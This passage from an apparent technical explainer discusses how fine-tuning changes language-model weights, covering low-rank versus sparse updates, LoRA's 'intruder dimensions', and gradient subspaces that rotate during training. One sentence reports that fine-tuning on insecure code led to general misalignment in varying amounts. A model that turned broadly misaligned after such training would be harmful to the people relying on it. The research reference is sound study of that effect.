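while its movement along any direction perpendicular to $a$ is no larger than in a single random draw. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, combining the answers of the best random changes improved accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions by roughly 10 percentage points. These changes were full-rank noise, and they helped because each had a small component in a useful direction. The method failed on a set of science questions, for which the loss curved too sharply for the linear approximation.

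A spread-out weight change can also look simple in the activations. To first order, a small weight change $\delta\theta$ moves an activation by

$$\delta h \approx J\,\delta\theta,$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the sensitivity of each activation entry to each weight. Averaging this over many prompts gives a single vector. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko took one gradient step on statements labeled true or false and compared the resulting average shift with a difference-of-means vector for true and false statements. At late layers the cosine reached about 0.58, so about a third of the shift's squared length lay along the contrast. Adding the shift as a steering vector also improved accuracy, although they call these results preliminary.

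The results from Zheng and colleagues are compatible with the success of rank-1 adapters at reinforcement learning on math. The adapter experiments show that a low-rank change can be enough. Zheng and colleagues show what training produced in their setting when nothing limited the rank or favored a simpler change. The two results would conflict only if trading speed for correctness required all the weaker directions in the weight difference, which Zheng and colleagues did not test. A test could keep only the ten strongest directions in each matrix and check whether moving along this smaller difference still trades speed for correctness.

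### Few changed weights, nearly full rank

A change can also alter few weights and still have full rank. The diagonal change in the example alters only 1% of the matrix's entries, but its rank is the highest possible.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that only 5% to 30% of the weights changed noticeably across ten models and seven training algorithms, including DPO. The changed weights were scattered through almost every matrix, and the updates to those matrices were nearly full-rank. Training only these weights from the start, with the rest frozen, produced almost the same model as training all the weights. SFT changed a much larger share of the weights.

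The researchers attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers close to what the model would already write. Some of the "unchanged" weights may also have received updates that were lost to rounding. In a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so a smaller update leaves the stored value as it was.

LoRA is poorly suited to producing sparse updates, because its product $BA$ normally changes every entry of a matrix. Yet sparse updates and LoRA can reach similar scores, which is another sign that many different weight changes produce the same behavior.

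### How LoRA and full fine-tuning differ inside

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) compared models that the two methods trained to similar performance. After full fine-tuning, the strongest singular vectors of each weight matrix remained close to those of the pretrained matrix. LoRA often added strong new singular vectors, which the paper calls intruder dimensions, that were nearly perpendicular to all the pretrained ones.

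Limiting the rank of a weight change makes such directions likely. A change with a total size (Frobenius norm) of 10 has a singular value of 1 in each direction if it is spread evenly over 100 directions, but a single singular value of 10 if it has rank 1. If the largest singular value of the original matrix is 8, the added rank-1 direction becomes the strongest in the matrix.

The intruder dimensions contributed to forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced their singular values after training, the models predicted pretraining text better and lost little performance on the new task. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning overall. But methods that score equally on the training task can differ in other behavior. For example, rank-1 adapters and full fine-tuning on insecure code scored equally on the task but led to very different amounts of general misalignment.

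### Linear structure that moves during training

Even if a low-dimensional subspace guides each training step, the total change could still have many dimensions, because the subspace can rotate during training. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested this by making models forget a task and relearn it. They trained a small transformer on four digit-sequence tasks, such as copying and sorting, then on one task alone until the model got much worse at another. Training briefly on all four tasks again restored some of the lost skill. They examined which subspaces contain the weight change from this recovery, then repeated the experiment with LoRA adapters on GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2.

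At any one moment, the gradients for a task lay in few directions, about 3 to 8 with the adapters. But the main gradient directions at the start of recovery contained only about 15% of the adapters' eventual change, and those from before the forgetting contained less than 2%. The subspace spanned by the first 10 recovery steps contained 77% of the change. Some overlap is expected because these steps are part of the change, but if all 50 steps had been equally long and perpendicular to one another, the first 10 would have contained only 20%.

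In the small transformer, the overlap between the original gradient subspace and the current one fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 within 100 steps. When the researchers confined recovery to the original subspace, the model solved 10% of the lost task's problems, compared with 30% without the restriction.

A bowl-shaped loss with two weights shows why the gradient can change direction during training. Suppose the loss is $2x^2 + y^2/2$, so its gradient is $(4x, y)$. With a starting point of (1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.2, the first three gradients are (4, 1), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.16, 0.64). Training first corrects mainly $x$, where the loss is steepest, and then turns toward $y$. Each step follows a single direction, but the whole path does not lie on one line. In a network with millions of weights, a long run can keep adding directions in this way, which may be one reason reinforcement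 learning ends with a high-rank change.

The moving subspace also fits the results of training adapters on two tasks. Accuracy on the worse task ended between 0% and 21% when the researchers finished one task before starting the other, and between 41% and 94% when they trained on both together. Qwen3 8B, by contrast, kept its earlier style preferences while learning new ones in sequence. Preferences about emojis and praise may interfere with each other less than digit tasks do, or a larger model may have more capacity for both.

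Evidence for low-rank gradients is weaker in larger models. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared the measured rank of gradients in Qwen models with that of random vectors of the same length. In the 3-billion-weight model, the gradients had a clearly lower rank than the random vectors. In the 7-billion-weight model, the ranks were almost the same, so the gradients' apparently low rank could have come from using too few samples.
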